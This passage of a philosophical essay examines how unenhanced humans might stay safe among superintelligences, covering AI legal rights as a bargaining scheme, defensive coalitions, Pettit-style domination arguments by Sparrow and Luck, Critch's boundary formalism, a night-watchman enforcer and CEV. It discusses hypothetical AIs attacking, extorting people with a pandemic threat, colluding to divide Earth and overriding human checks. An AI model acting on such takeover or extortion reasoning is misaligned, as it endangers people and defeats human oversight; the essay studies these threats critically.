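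Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the basic rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, which corporations already have. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could still enforce smaller contracts. If an AI designed a vaccine in return for some computing time and the buyer didn't provide it, the AI could sue. In the model, each side gains 3 points per trade, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has more than the 5,000 points it could have got by attacking.

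The model ignores discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but this is true only if both sides are very patient. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series adds up to 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 points, so attacking yields more. Trading yields more only if the discount is below 0.06% per round. A small chance in every round that the other side will stop trading has the same effect as discounting.

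Even with patient players, the game still has a second stable outcome in which both sides attack, because neither wants to be the only one not attacking. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before AIs become dangerous, so that AIs have evidence that humans mean to cooperate. They would not give AIs the right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private, and the law might require AIs to report how they use their computing power. An AI with property would at least have something to lose if it broke these rules.

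There is some evidence that trade reduces conflict between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But human groups can do one another serious harm, and a superintelligence might have much less to fear from the residents of a homeland.

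The online post *Consider granting AIs freedom* takes up the proposal and adds that AIs with legal freedoms would have less reason to hide their goals. A commenter replies that an AI will look for ways around any rule that keeps it from something it wants. His example is an AI whose human business partners are managing their side of a contract badly. The AI could double its expected wealth by starting a pandemic that kills them, with a 40% chance of getting caught. It may well take the risk, even though it can own property. Paying it not to release the disease would be giving in to extortion, and another AI could make the same threat five minutes later.

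According to the post, some AIs would still do harm, but the great majority would probably have no compelling reason to. That would be a good result for most laws, which still work when a few offenders break them. But a single AI with a plague might be able to kill everyone on an undefended Earth.

### A coalition against aggressors

Somebody therefore has to stop the few that attack anyway. An "AI Leviathan" would be a coalition of AIs and humans that unites against any member or newcomer trying to dominate the rest. It would have more collective force than a loose balance of powers, but no single mind would command it. Small human groups have long restrained bullies in much the same way, since a few armed people can stop the strongest man among them.

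This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's deck of cards, which assumes that each victim stands alone. If ten equally strong powers have promised to defend one another, a hostile newcomer of the same strength is outnumbered ten to one. If the ten keep growing while newcomers start small, later arrivals will be less dangerous than early ones, and the total risk may stay small. For example, if the first arrival has a 1% chance of ending the peace and this chance falls by a tenth with each new arrival, the chances add up to no more than 10%, however many arrive.

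The coalition fails if one power becomes stronger than all the others together, which is a serious possibility when wealth and computing power are so unevenly spread. It could also fail because each member hopes the others will do the fighting. This would hurt unenhanced humans most, since they could offer the coalition little in return for protection. And if developers have copied one another's designs, a shared flaw could turn every member into an aggressor at once.

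### Collusion among AIs, and people with little to sell

Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player in their game, and they think this may be realistic. Copies of one AI with the same goals could coordinate so closely that they would act as a single decision-maker. The first such AI might also discourage investment in rivals. A world with a billion AIs could then contain only one or two real powers.

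Many designs and owners would make this less likely, but AIs with different goals could still strike a deal at the residents' expense. Suppose five powers have been quarrelling over energy in the inner Solar System. They might settle it by dividing up the Earth, because its residents are the only party that none of them needs.

Whether they need the residents depends partly on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job if your time is worth more elsewhere. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible but is short of computing power. It could maintain its servers better than any human, but every chip it uses to steer a repair robot is one less for finding primes, so it may pay people to do the repairs. If it is short of energy instead, humans compete with it for what it needs most, and it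 does better to seize the power supply and let them starve.

This argument offers less to people who decline enhancement. Salib and Goldstein suggest that devices linking brains to computers might help humans stay useful as AIs improve, but residents of a homeland have refused that kind of upgrade. Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that rights make no difference if an AI is so powerful that it would lose almost nothing in a war and gain almost nothing from trade.

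Still, residents may not need much bargaining power if all they want is Earth. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gives them more. If the humans' chance of winning were only 1%, they could expect 0.8% from fighting and the AIs 79.2%, so both sides would still do better with any deal that gave humans between 0.8% and 20.8%. If Earth were worth only its share of the Solar System's mass, AIs would have no reason to fight for it unless they could win while losing less than three-millionths of everything. But mass could be a poor measure of Earth's value early on, when nearly all the factories and computers are here.

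Peterson and colleagues expect human skills to lose most of their economic value, and they want to give people capital to trade with instead. They take up Drexler's idea of an "Inheritance Day", on which every living person receives an equal share of all the unclaimed resources in space. Yudkowsky's Sysop would also divide the Solar System equally, but under this plan the owners would hold ordinary property that they could sell or invest in a rapidly growing economy. A trust could release the wealth gradually, because most people have never managed that much.

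A resident could use her share to pay several powers to protect Earth, and they would have a reason to keep a good customer alive. But the shares are handed out only once, so if she sold hers and spent the money, her grandchildren might have nothing to offer. Owning a distant asteroid also means little unless stronger minds respect the claim, and Drexler's version relies on active shields to prevent theft. Something else would therefore have to establish the peace, which the residents' wealth would then make more stable.

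### Cruelty behind borders

A balance of powers can protect its members without helping the victims inside their borders. Yudkowsky's hell polis, where rulers create and torture digital minds behind perfect defences, could be a reliable trading partner that never attacks anyone. The other powers would have little selfish reason to interfere.

Private-law rights would probably not help these victims. Salib and Goldstein would extend the rights to AIs that can use them for their own benefit, and they set aside the question of which AIs can suffer. A mind that its creator has locked inside a computer can't make a contract or go to court, and it might have no skills to sell.

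In principle, the network of automatic monitors could do more if the powers agreed that torture should trigger an alarm. Like the Sysop, the monitors would then need access to every computer before the walls went up, and they would have to be able to recognise suffering. A coalition that did all this would give up much of the independence that made having many powers attractive. If it isn't willing to, its members have to accept that terrible things may happen behind some borders.

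### What evidence would settle attack against defence

The argument for many powers is strongest if defence takes few resources. Salib and Goldstein instead assume that attacking is better than having to defend, and their prisoner's dilemma depends on this assumption. Suppose that good defences cut the gain from a one-sided attack from 5,000 to 2,500 and let the victim keep 2,000. Each side would then do better by leaving the other in peace, getting 3,000 instead of 2,500 if the other was peaceful and 2,000 instead of 1,000 if the other attacked. There would be no dilemma, even without new rights for AIs.

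The most useful evidence would compare the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to stop it, and show how that ratio changes as both sides improve. In software, researchers could give AI attackers and AI defenders equal budgets and see who wins, particularly on systems with proofs of security. If the attackers kept getting in through the hardware or the staff, the proofs would be much less reassuring. In biology, researchers could compare the time it takes to make and spread a new disease with the time it takes to detect it and protect everybody. In space, much would depend on how early a defender could spot an incoming object and how much it would cost to divert it.

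Evidence about timing would also matter, because a coalition can defend its members only if help arrives before the attack is over. Ten allies that need a day to respond are little use to a homeland that an aggressor can destroy in an hour. And if it takes twenty units of defence to stop one unit of attack, an aggressor could overwhelm ten allies, each as strong as itself, even if they all responded at once.

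Earth may remain hard to defend even if digital minds become easy to protect. A digital mind can keep copies of itself in distant places, so an attacker has to find and destroy every copy. Unenhanced humans have one body each, and in a homeland they all depend on the same air and food supply. So even if a polis survived every attack in tests, Earth might not. If Earth couldn't be defended, its residents' allies might still deter an attacker by threatening to punish it afterwards, provided they could identify it.

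## The objection that a kind protector is still a master

The residents stay safe only because stronger minds choose to protect them, whether a single enforcer or a coalition guards the homeland. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that this dependence would make people unfree no matter how well those minds behaved. He thinks that even complete success in building a Friendly AI would be a disaster for human freedom.

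### What Pettit means by domination

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) repeats Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment.

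The word "capacity" means that someone who never gives an order can still be a master. The words "certain choices" mean that domination can cover only part of a life. For example, an employer might dominate a woman at work but have no power over whom she marries.

Pettit calls interference arbitrary if the person subject to it has no control over it, even if it is wise and kind. An order from a wise uncle is arbitrary if nobody in the family can overrule him. A tax need not be arbitrary, even for someone who hates paying it, if she and her fellow citizens share control of the government that sets it.

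A more familiar view, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, is that people are free when no one interferes with them. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that for Pettit, freedom depends instead on not having a master. A slave with an indulgent owner may face little interference but still has a master, whereas a good law interferes with citizens without giving them one. Some philosophers still prefer the negative view, and Sparrow's objection is much weaker for them because they would mainly care how often the enforcer was likely to interfere.

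### Sparrow's argument

Luck breaks Sparrow's argument into premises, which come to roughly this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. Therefore, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

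Few people would deny the first premise, and the next two follow from what Pettit means by freedom and domination. A defender of Friendly AI is most likely to object to the fourth, and Sparrow considers several such objections.

A friendly AI might interfere only when it was in people's interests. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Pettit similarly says that a paternalist who acts on his view of your interests and discounts your own view is imposing his will on you.

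In a free republic, a government has to listen to its citizens and lose its power if they remain unconvinced. Their ultimate check is that they can overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so even if it asked people what they wanted before it did anything, it could stop asking whenever it chose.

The AI's makers might also guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow thinks people would still be at its mercy if it could harm them whenever it wanted to, and would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that a mind with built-in limits on its desires would count as an agent. If its motives were fixed, any mistake in them would also be permanent.

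The comparison with pets comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who said in 1970 that if we're lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, later said that he wanted to be the family pet. Sparrow argues that a dog has the run of the house only as long as its owner allows it. He also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Humans couldn't do this with a superintelligence, because they would have reason to please it.

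*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) adds that people treat animals in different ways, keeping them as companions, experimenting on them and eating them, and that the same relationship often involves both care and control. A limited enforcer would probably treat residents less like spaniels than like deer in a nature reserve, which feed themselves and rarely see a warden. Sparrow's objection applies to the deer as well, since the wardens could decide to cull them.

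He concludes that if AI research might lead to superintelligence, concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt it. But he allows that people might, in some circumstances, be right to accept life as pets, so he treats the loss of freedom as a very great harm that something else could conceivably outweigh.

Sparrow's argument is strongest as a reason not to create superintelligences. It gives much less guidance to the homeland's residents, who live in a world that already has them. Dismissing the enforcer would not make the residents free, because every mind outside the homeland could then interfere with them at will.

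### Luck's reply

Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, tests the argument by putting God in the place of the AI. If people should not want anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, it seems they should not want God to exist. Many people, including some who don't believe in God, want him to exist. They must either give up that wish or reject one of Sparrow's premises.

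Luck's comparison requires only that God have at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly AI. This God need not belong to any particular religion or ever have acted in the world, as long as he is able to intervene.

Luck then looks for a difference that would exempt God from the charge of domination, and finds none. God's goodness doesn't exempt him, because a benevolent ruler can still dominate. God might consult people, but they couldn't remove him. Humans would certainly fail the eyeball test. Philosophers don't usually deny that a perfectly good God is an agent, even though he cannot want to do wrong. Luck adds that you too, he hopes, are unable to form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and you are still an agent.

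He therefore suggests rejecting the first premise, at least if it means that people should want as much freedom as possible. He describes two futures to show why. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps humans invent technologies that slowly corrupt them. They become decadent and frightened of rivals, and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests and prevents humanity from doing this.

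Only the second AI dominates humanity, yet the second future is clearly better. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally" free, meaning as free as possible while something exists that could interfere if, and only if, interfering were right. The loss of freedom would not be bad if the right kind of agent caused it.

Such an agent would not prevent every wrong. Luck thinks it should stop a parent who burns a child with a cigarette, but not one who scolds a child a little too harshly. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents have to dominate their children to some extent, because removing that power would deprive the children of intimacy and adequate care. Gheaus thinks parents should dominate their children only as much as they must to raise them well.

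One weakness of the comparison with God is that people have to decide whether to build a superintelligence, whereas nobody has to decide whether to build God. Wanting a perfectly good being to exist is different from funding a laboratory that might produce a good master or a bad one. God is also good by definition, while engineers would have to make an AI good and then find some way to confirm that it was. Luck accepts much of this. He says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent, and that building one may well be very bad for other reasons.

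The two futures are more persuasive, but they show only that somebody should be able to stop humanity from doing something monstrous. A strong alliance of aliens could also have stopped it, without anyone holding unchecked power. The example also concerns a humanity strong enough to conquer the galaxy, and unenhanced residents of Earth are far weaker. It gives a better reason for an enforcer to have power over the minds outside the homeland than over the people in it, although a resident who could build a dangerous AI in her house would be an exception.

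Parenting is a poor guide too, as Luck partly concedes, because adults lack the vulnerabilities that justify controlling children. Children also outgrow their parents' control, and in many countries a court can remove them from a cruel home. Gheaus's standard still applies, though. If residents have to live under an enforcer, they can ask for the least dominating one that will keep them alive.

Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* that letting a super-AI decide how much freedom people need is highly problematic if people understand how it works, and even more so if they don't. Ignorance would make things worse because people who don't understand an AI have no assurance that it is good unless they get it from somewhere else. A believer, by contrast, may trust God without understanding him because she is already sure that he is good.

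### A resident who meets one refusal

Suppose a woman lives on Earth for ninety years under a limited enforcer. She farms, quarrels with the local council and publishes rude poems about the enforcer. One afternoon she tries to build a weapon in her barn, and her machine tools will not make the last part. Nobody punishes her. The blocked part is the only restriction she ever notices, much as Yudkowsky imagined for the Sysop.

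The enforcer has the capacity to interfere, and it interfered in a choice she could otherwise have made. Whether the interference was arbitrary depends on facts she can't see from the barn. If residents adopted the ban on weapons, can repeal it, and can get a mistaken refusal reversed, the enforcer is acting much like a police officer who confiscates a bomb. If nobody can overrule the enforcer, its refusal is arbitrary in Pettit's sense, even if every resident agrees with it.

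The same question arises about everything else she does. An enforcer that can stop her machine tools can presumably stop her printing press. If nobody could prevent that, it dominates her when she publishes her poems, although it has never interfered with them.

Ethicists have argued over a very similar case, the "God Machine" of Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, an imaginary device that makes gravely immoral acts impossible and otherwise leaves people alone. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu compare it to the law, which also restricts people without making them slaves. They admit that the machine goes further, because people can break a law and take the punishment, but they think the horror of the acts it prevents justifies the extra restriction. In another passage, quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they say that sparing people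 from serious crimes would outweigh any loss of freedom.

Sparrow disagreed in *Better living through chemistry*. He used Pettit's theory to argue that the machine might make people unfree even if it intervened only when they chose to act immorally. The philosopher John Harris compared accepting the machine to selling oneself into slavery, and asked how anyone would regulate, challenge or review what it did.

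Harris's comparison with slavery seems exaggerated, but he asks a good question. The woman in the barn might have been making a tractor part that the enforcer mistook for a detonator. Persson and Savulescu give a good reason to block real weapons, but they need a further argument to show that the machine should make the final decision about what counts as a weapon.

An enforcer that only jams machine tools interferes less with a person's freedom than a mechanism that controls her decisions. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris quotes a description of a related mechanism inside the brain, which would irresistibly change a person's decision if she were about to decide on something wrong. The enforcer leaves her free to want a weapon, to plan it and to complain that she can't have it.

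In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) applies Pettit's test to a design close to a limited enforcer. In this design, a single superintelligence has a narrow constitutional mandate, such as watching for existential risks or checking that states keep a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can override or dissolve the arrangement, and must renew it periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to fulfil its mandate.

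Rost finds that even a kind superintelligent enforcer dominates people, because the gap in ability gives it power they can't control. The usual remedy for a dominating institution is to replace its officials or rewrite its mandate. Legislators can do this to a central bank because their own economists can help them tell whether it is doing its job. People may be unable to judge a superintelligence this way, and a right to override it is worth little if they can't use that right.

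People may also be unable to tell when they should use it. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it. The enforcer could probably explain why it refused to make a detonator. But if it banned a new soil bacterium because of something that might happen in two hundred years, the residents' council might be unable to judge whether it was right.

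Rost's tests may make this result inevitable, since they come from theories that expect citizens to understand and contest what their rulers do. Rost correctly replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions, but a design that assumes a mind far more capable than any human institution leaves little room for a different answer on domination.

### Whether an enforcer could be like physics

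Yudkowsky hoped that a good superintelligence would become as unobtrusive as the laws of nature. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI online, makes a related comparison in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. Humans obey physics in every detail, yet physics doesn't coerce anyone. In the same way, he argues, a superintelligence could arrange the whole world without taking people's decisions away from them. One of its aims could be to leave people uncoerced, and they could keep some autonomy simply because they were there before it.

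This is right about coercion. The woman's poems are her own work even if a superintelligence manages every atom around her. But Pettit objects to what someone else *could* do to her, and the comparison with gravity fails there because an enforcer, unlike gravity, could decide tomorrow to make an exception of her farm.

Some philosophers think it matters a great deal whether an obstacle comes from an agent. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* describes a dispute about when a person's desires are really her own. On one view, a psychiatric disorder can stop them from being her own, just as a manipulator can. Others hold that only control by a third party can do this, which makes the question a political one about who has power over whom. Pettit's theory of freedom is political in the same way, so it implies that a mountain blocking a road does not dominate the people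 who want to use it.

The table applies his test to different reasons why the woman might fail to get her weapon.

| Why she can't build it | Could anyone decide otherwise? | Do residents control that decision? | Does it dominate her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chemistry doesn't work | No | There is no decision | No |
| Police enforce a law that residents can repeal | Yes | Yes, jointly | No |
| An enforcer refuses, and nobody can overrule it | Yes | No | Yes |
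| An enforcer built a fixed barrier and then destroyed itself | No longer | No | Not now, though the enforcer did while it existed |

The last row is the closest that an enforcer could come to working like a law of physics. With nobody in charge, the residents would have no master, but there would also be nobody to fix the barrier when it blocked a medicine by mistake, or to deal with an attacker that its designer had not foreseen. An enforcer that can respond to new threats has to use judgement, and that judgement puts the residents in its power.

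### Good motives or a check from outside

Sparrow and Luck agree that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people. Sparrow thinks power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can stop it. Luck would accept power that nobody can stop if its holder would use it only for the right reasons. Luck also points to a passage in which Pettit wonders whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the free state he describes, but acknowledges that the passage may be only a rhetorical flourish.

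Residents can't rely on an enforcer's good motives alone, because an agent that always does right may still act against them, as the AI in Luck's second future does. A perfectly moral enforcer would give up the homeland if it concluded that somebody else had a better claim to it.

Residents would also need a way to know that its motives were good. They could judge it by its record, as people judge a doctor whose reasoning they can't follow. Rost points out that this works only if they can assess the record independently, and a superintelligence could shape the measures they used.

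But a check from outside is hard to keep separate from motives. A corrigible superintelligence, as Rost notes, accepts constraints that it could overcome, so residents who hold an off switch are still relying on the enforcer's goodwill. Humans can't supply a fully independent check unless some part of the enforcer's power really is beyond its control. (Whether anyone could build such a thing is a practical question about how to stop the enforcer from ruling.)

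Humans could check a superintelligence without force. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a selfish superintelligence that can either trade with humans or steal from them. It cooperates when humans can credibly punish it, because unrestrained theft makes them flee and reduces its future income. This would give people some control over even an AI with no good motives. But this check offers little to residents of a protected homeland, who would have to give it up to flee, and whose enforcer may not need anything they produce.

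### Whether many superintelligences would be any better

If humans are too weak to check a superintelligence, other superintelligences might do it. Rost says that having several of them, with different goals and the ability to check one another, would change the analysis of domination, and suggests that any workable proposal would probably need this. If one enforcer wanted to shut down the woman's printing press, four others might block it.

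Pettit's test is stricter than this. It requires that the people subject to interference control it, and in this case the other four powers do. They may protect the press because they value free speech, or because they don't want a rival to gain influence on Earth. If their reasons change, the woman can't make them keep protecting it. If all five agree to shut it down, she is no better off than she was under a single power.

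So Sparrow's objection does apply to a world of many superintelligences. Residents couldn't deal with any of them as equals, and would survive only because enough of them were willing to restrain the rest. Somebody who regards all domination as unacceptable has no reason to prefer the coalition, and should want no superintelligence at all. Nesov thinks this option is not available in the long run. He assumes that if humanity survives, it will live under superintelligent governance, even if people take their time and solve alignment.

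Pettit, however, treats freedom from domination as a matter of degree, varying in both intensity and extent. On that basis, residents could be freer under many powers than under one. They might play one power off against another, or appeal to a second when the first refuses them. They would have still more control if the powers had bound themselves to act on a vote of the residents and to restrain any member that ignored it. But if each power could enforce its own demands without interference from the rest, residents might have to please five masters instead of one.

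## What the enforcer would have to value

If residents can't control the enforcer, its values matter even more. One view is that it needs only a short list of limits to enforce, leaving people to decide everything else. Another is that it needs the whole of human values, because any short list will leave out something people would hate to lose. A short list would be easier to write and check, but an enforcer that follows one may do nothing about a disaster that isn't on it. An enforcer with full human values could find a reason to intervene almost anywhere.

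### Measuring a boundary

The shortest list has one item, which is to respect boundaries. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, tried to make this idea exact in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). His boundaries include cell membranes, garden fences and national borders. For any living system, he divides the world into four parts:

- V, the viscera, or the inside of the system
- P, the passive boundary, which the outside mostly controls and which serves as the system's perceptions
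- A, the active boundary, which the inside mostly controls and which serves as its actions
- E, the environment, meaning everything else

For a farmer, V includes her brain and heart, P is what reaches her senses, and A is what she says and does. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* models the same division with two chains of cause and effect, one for the farmer and one for her environment. In each chain, the state at one moment affects the state at the next, and the two chains affect each other through the boundary. Statisticians call this kind of boundary a Markov blanket. If you know its state and the farmer's internal state, information about the environment won't help you further predict what happens inside her next.

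Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leak inwards, which he calls infiltration:

Infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

The primes mark the state one moment later. *I* is conditional mutual information, here the number of bits of information the environment provides about the farmer's next state beyond what her present internal state, actions and perceptions already provide. *Agg* combines the values for all moments into one number, for instance by averaging them.

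Suppose that a machine outside her house tosses a fair coin at every moment, and that the result can reach her in different ways.

| How the coin affects her | Average infiltration |
|---|---|
| It doesn't | 0 bits |
| A radio announces each result and she acts on what she hears | 0 bits |
| A hidden device sets one of her nerve cells to match each result | 1 bit |
| The same device gets it wrong one time in ten | 0.53 bits |

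The radio may change her behaviour far more than the device does, but it adds nothing to the measure because its influence comes through her ears. A matching formula measures exfiltration, the information that leaks out of her without passing through her actions, so it would count a secret brain scan but not someone reading her published poems.

The infiltration formula doesn't identify harm very well by itself. If P includes everything that happens at her skin, and the moments are short enough, infiltration is zero even for a bullet, because the bullet is in her skin before it is in her heart. Mutual information also depends on which histories you consider possible. A bomb that is certain to go off at noon carries no information, so it adds nothing to infiltration unless the calculation includes histories in which it doesn't go off.

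Critch's definition also describes a living system by a decision rule, which gives the probabilities of what the system will do and become next, based on its insides, actions and perceptions. The system survives as long as the rule keeps describing it well. This helps with the bullet, because the rule that described the farmer yesterday no longer describes the farmer afterwards.

The decision rule also leaves room for consent. Critch imagines two paramecia, which are single-celled creatures, opening their membranes to exchange DNA. The DNA crosses both boundaries, but neither creature violates the other's, because each opened its membrane by following its own rule. He also speculates that colonies of very different living systems tend to develop standard ways of respecting boundaries, since information and causation are ideas they can share. If he is right, the minds outside a homeland could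 agree to leave its residents' boundaries alone without caring about music or romance.

### The night watchman

David Dalrymple, an AI researcher who writes as "davidad", wanted to build a limited enforcer on this idea. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* collects his remarks from 2022 and 2023. (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the least you can release that still works.) He proposed a "night watchman" singleton that would only ensure a basic level of security for its citizens, who might include AIs. Everybody could then have their own AI, because the watchman would stop those AIs from going to war. It might defend even an aggressor's boundaries.

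His hope depends on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, where "deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions. The hypothesis is that there is a set of features, which humans can understand, that can feasibly all be kept near zero, and that doing so would make existential safety very likely. Boundary violations are his main candidate for these features. An enforcer that prevented them would protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, because a tumour grows inside the boundary.

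A critic in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubts that any finite list of duties would be enough. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple agrees that an enforcer would probably need instructions in addition to boundaries, about things like clean air and water, but he expects the extra list to be manageable.

He also sketched what the watchman would try to maximise. Each citizen gets one score for how badly anyone has violated her boundaries and another for how far she falls short of a basic share of natural resources. Both scores are zero at best and negative otherwise. The watchman's utility is the lowest score any citizen has.

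The formula prevents the watchman from sacrificing one resident for the comfort of a million. Taken literally, it also has an ugly consequence. Suppose that one resident faces a violation of −10, and that the watchman could prevent it by inflicting −9 on each of ten thousand others. The lowest score would rise from −10 to −9, so the watchman would do it. Searching every house every night to stop one murder is a realistic version of this choice. (Dalrymple put the formula in a tweet, so it would be unfair to treat it as a finished design.)

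An enforcer that minimises boundary violations might also favour an empty Earth, which would have none. It couldn't kill the residents without violating their boundaries, but it could talk them out of having children. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* is sympathetic to Dalrymple but rejects having an AI minimise violations. Dalrymple's August 2023 proposal instead uses boundaries to test plans. People would confine a superintelligence, ask it for plans that solve limited tasks within a fixed time, and use only those that verifiably leave human boundaries intact. This is safer, but probably too slow to defend a homeland against a surprise attack.

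Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, independently made a similar proposal in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). He sees the watchman as a first step and leaves most of what people might want from the future for later.

### Working out what people would want

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), directly addresses the larger question. In his introductory example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. Because the diamond is actually in box B, Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, even though he has decided on box A.

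CEV does the same for humanity, on much harder questions. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It acts where those wishes agree. It also tracks three difficulties. "Spread" means it can't predict what someone would want, "muddle" means her wishes contradict one another, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now.

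Applying this to people who decline enhancement is odd, because Yudkowsky lets "thought faster" include thinking smarter. The farmer is then represented by a smarter version of herself, with the kind of upgrade she turned down, who may think that staying on Earth was a mistake. His design offers some protection, since it is supposed to count only the changes to herself that she would want it to count.

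He also suggests that as people's future selves become more remote, their commands should lose much more force than their warnings. If those remote selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow, he doesn't think this would justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake, though it may justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes. By the same reasoning, the enforcer shouldn't push a farmer off her land just because a wiser version of her would be enthusiastic about uploading.

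When people disagree, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, adds that where people's wishes don't cohere, the AI should leave the matter alone. For example, if nearly everyone would want the AI to save them from being turned into paperclips but they would never agree on pizza toppings, it should save them and let them choose their own toppings. Residents might do fairly well under these rules, because most of humanity may hardly care about Earth, while the people who live there care intensely.

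The bargaining rules still need great care. One way to let strong minorities count is to have delegates for different views negotiate, with a randomly chosen person's wishes deciding everything if they fail to agree. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with showing how badly this could go. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for the others, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as an ordinary person's rule is good. A random choice is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else, so they would be better off giving the 1% every resource in the universe in return for a promise to do no harm.

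People also disagree about who should get a say. Arbital would count every living human equally, including small children and members of uncontacted tribes, and let them decide whether to give weight to animals or the dead. A commenter replies that a rich woman could argue for weighting people by their present influence, a traditionalist for including everyone who ever lived, and a mother of many for counting future generations. He doubts that any of these is the obvious choice.

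### Why not write in the right principles

Yudkowsky rejects programming an AI with a list of values, even a good one. His objection would apply to a founder who, out of care for the homeland, wrote "Earth belongs to unenhanced humans" into the enforcer's code. He points out that human psychology contains hundreds of drives. If programmers copied only ten of them, even perfectly, the AI would ignore the rest, and it might keep people from harm at the cost of their freedom. People who write such lists also assume the AI will interpret them with ordinary human common sense, which it may not have.

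The enforcer's programmers could also be wrong. An Arbital example has ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence with their own ideals, which would have included glorious death in combat. Yudkowsky asks what advice you would give to terrorists who were writing such an AI and sincerely feared making a mistake. Telling them to adopt your values wouldn't help, because they would tell you to adopt theirs. The best advice for both sides is to build something that could discover its programmers' errors. So the founder should ask what she would want a programmer who considers biological life a disease to build.

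In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, Hanson objected that a preference for a fair procedure is still a preference, and that Yudkowsky would be giving the AI his own. Yudkowsky replied that someone who divides a pie into three equal shares isn't on the same moral level as someone who takes all of it. Both points seem right to me, because choosing CEV imposes something, but much less than choosing a finished way of life would.

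Yudkowsky also separates two jobs that CEV might do. It could be a starting process used only to find out what humanity wants to build, or it could be the society people end up with, which he calls a "Nice Place to Live". He thinks many attractive features belong only in the finished society, because they are guesses and some are hard to remove. He eventually included his own rules about distance and strength of agreement among these features, so residents couldn't count on them from the beginning.

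He applies this reasoning to individual rights. A process that begins with everyone's joint wishes can decide to give each person full control over her own life, but the reverse is impossible because nobody would have the authority to change how individuals deal with one another. He guesses that humanity would adopt a permanent bill of rights, but expects that if he wrote ten rights himself, at least three would be wrong. CEV could therefore produce a charter for Earth, but nobody could write one into it at the start.

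The philosopher Will MacAskill recommends a similar stopping point, which he calls "viatopia". As Wiblin summarises it, society should aim for a state from which it can steer towards something truly good, because nobody yet knows what an ideal future looks like.

The two camps agree more about timing than about content. Arbital says that CEV is far too complicated for anyone's first superintelligence, and that developers should begin with an AI that performs a limited task to end the immediate danger. Dalrymple also wanted to end the danger first. They still disagree about whether anyone can describe even the limited task without bringing in most of human morality.

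### Five cases for both designs

Suppose that a digital mind writes to the residents and persuades half of them to leave. The letters reach them through their eyes, and they make up their own minds, so infiltration is zero. A boundary enforcer could forbid the writer to scan their brains, since that would be exfiltration. But a superintelligence might learn nearly as much from their published letters and diaries, and then work out what to write to move each reader. To stop this, the enforcer would need to tell persuasion from manipulation, which it can't do by measuring how many bits cross the boundary. An enforcer guided by CEV would at least ask whether a resident would still want to go if she understood how the letter had worked on her. But the answer would come from an extrapolated version of her, who may find the digital life attractive for other reasons.

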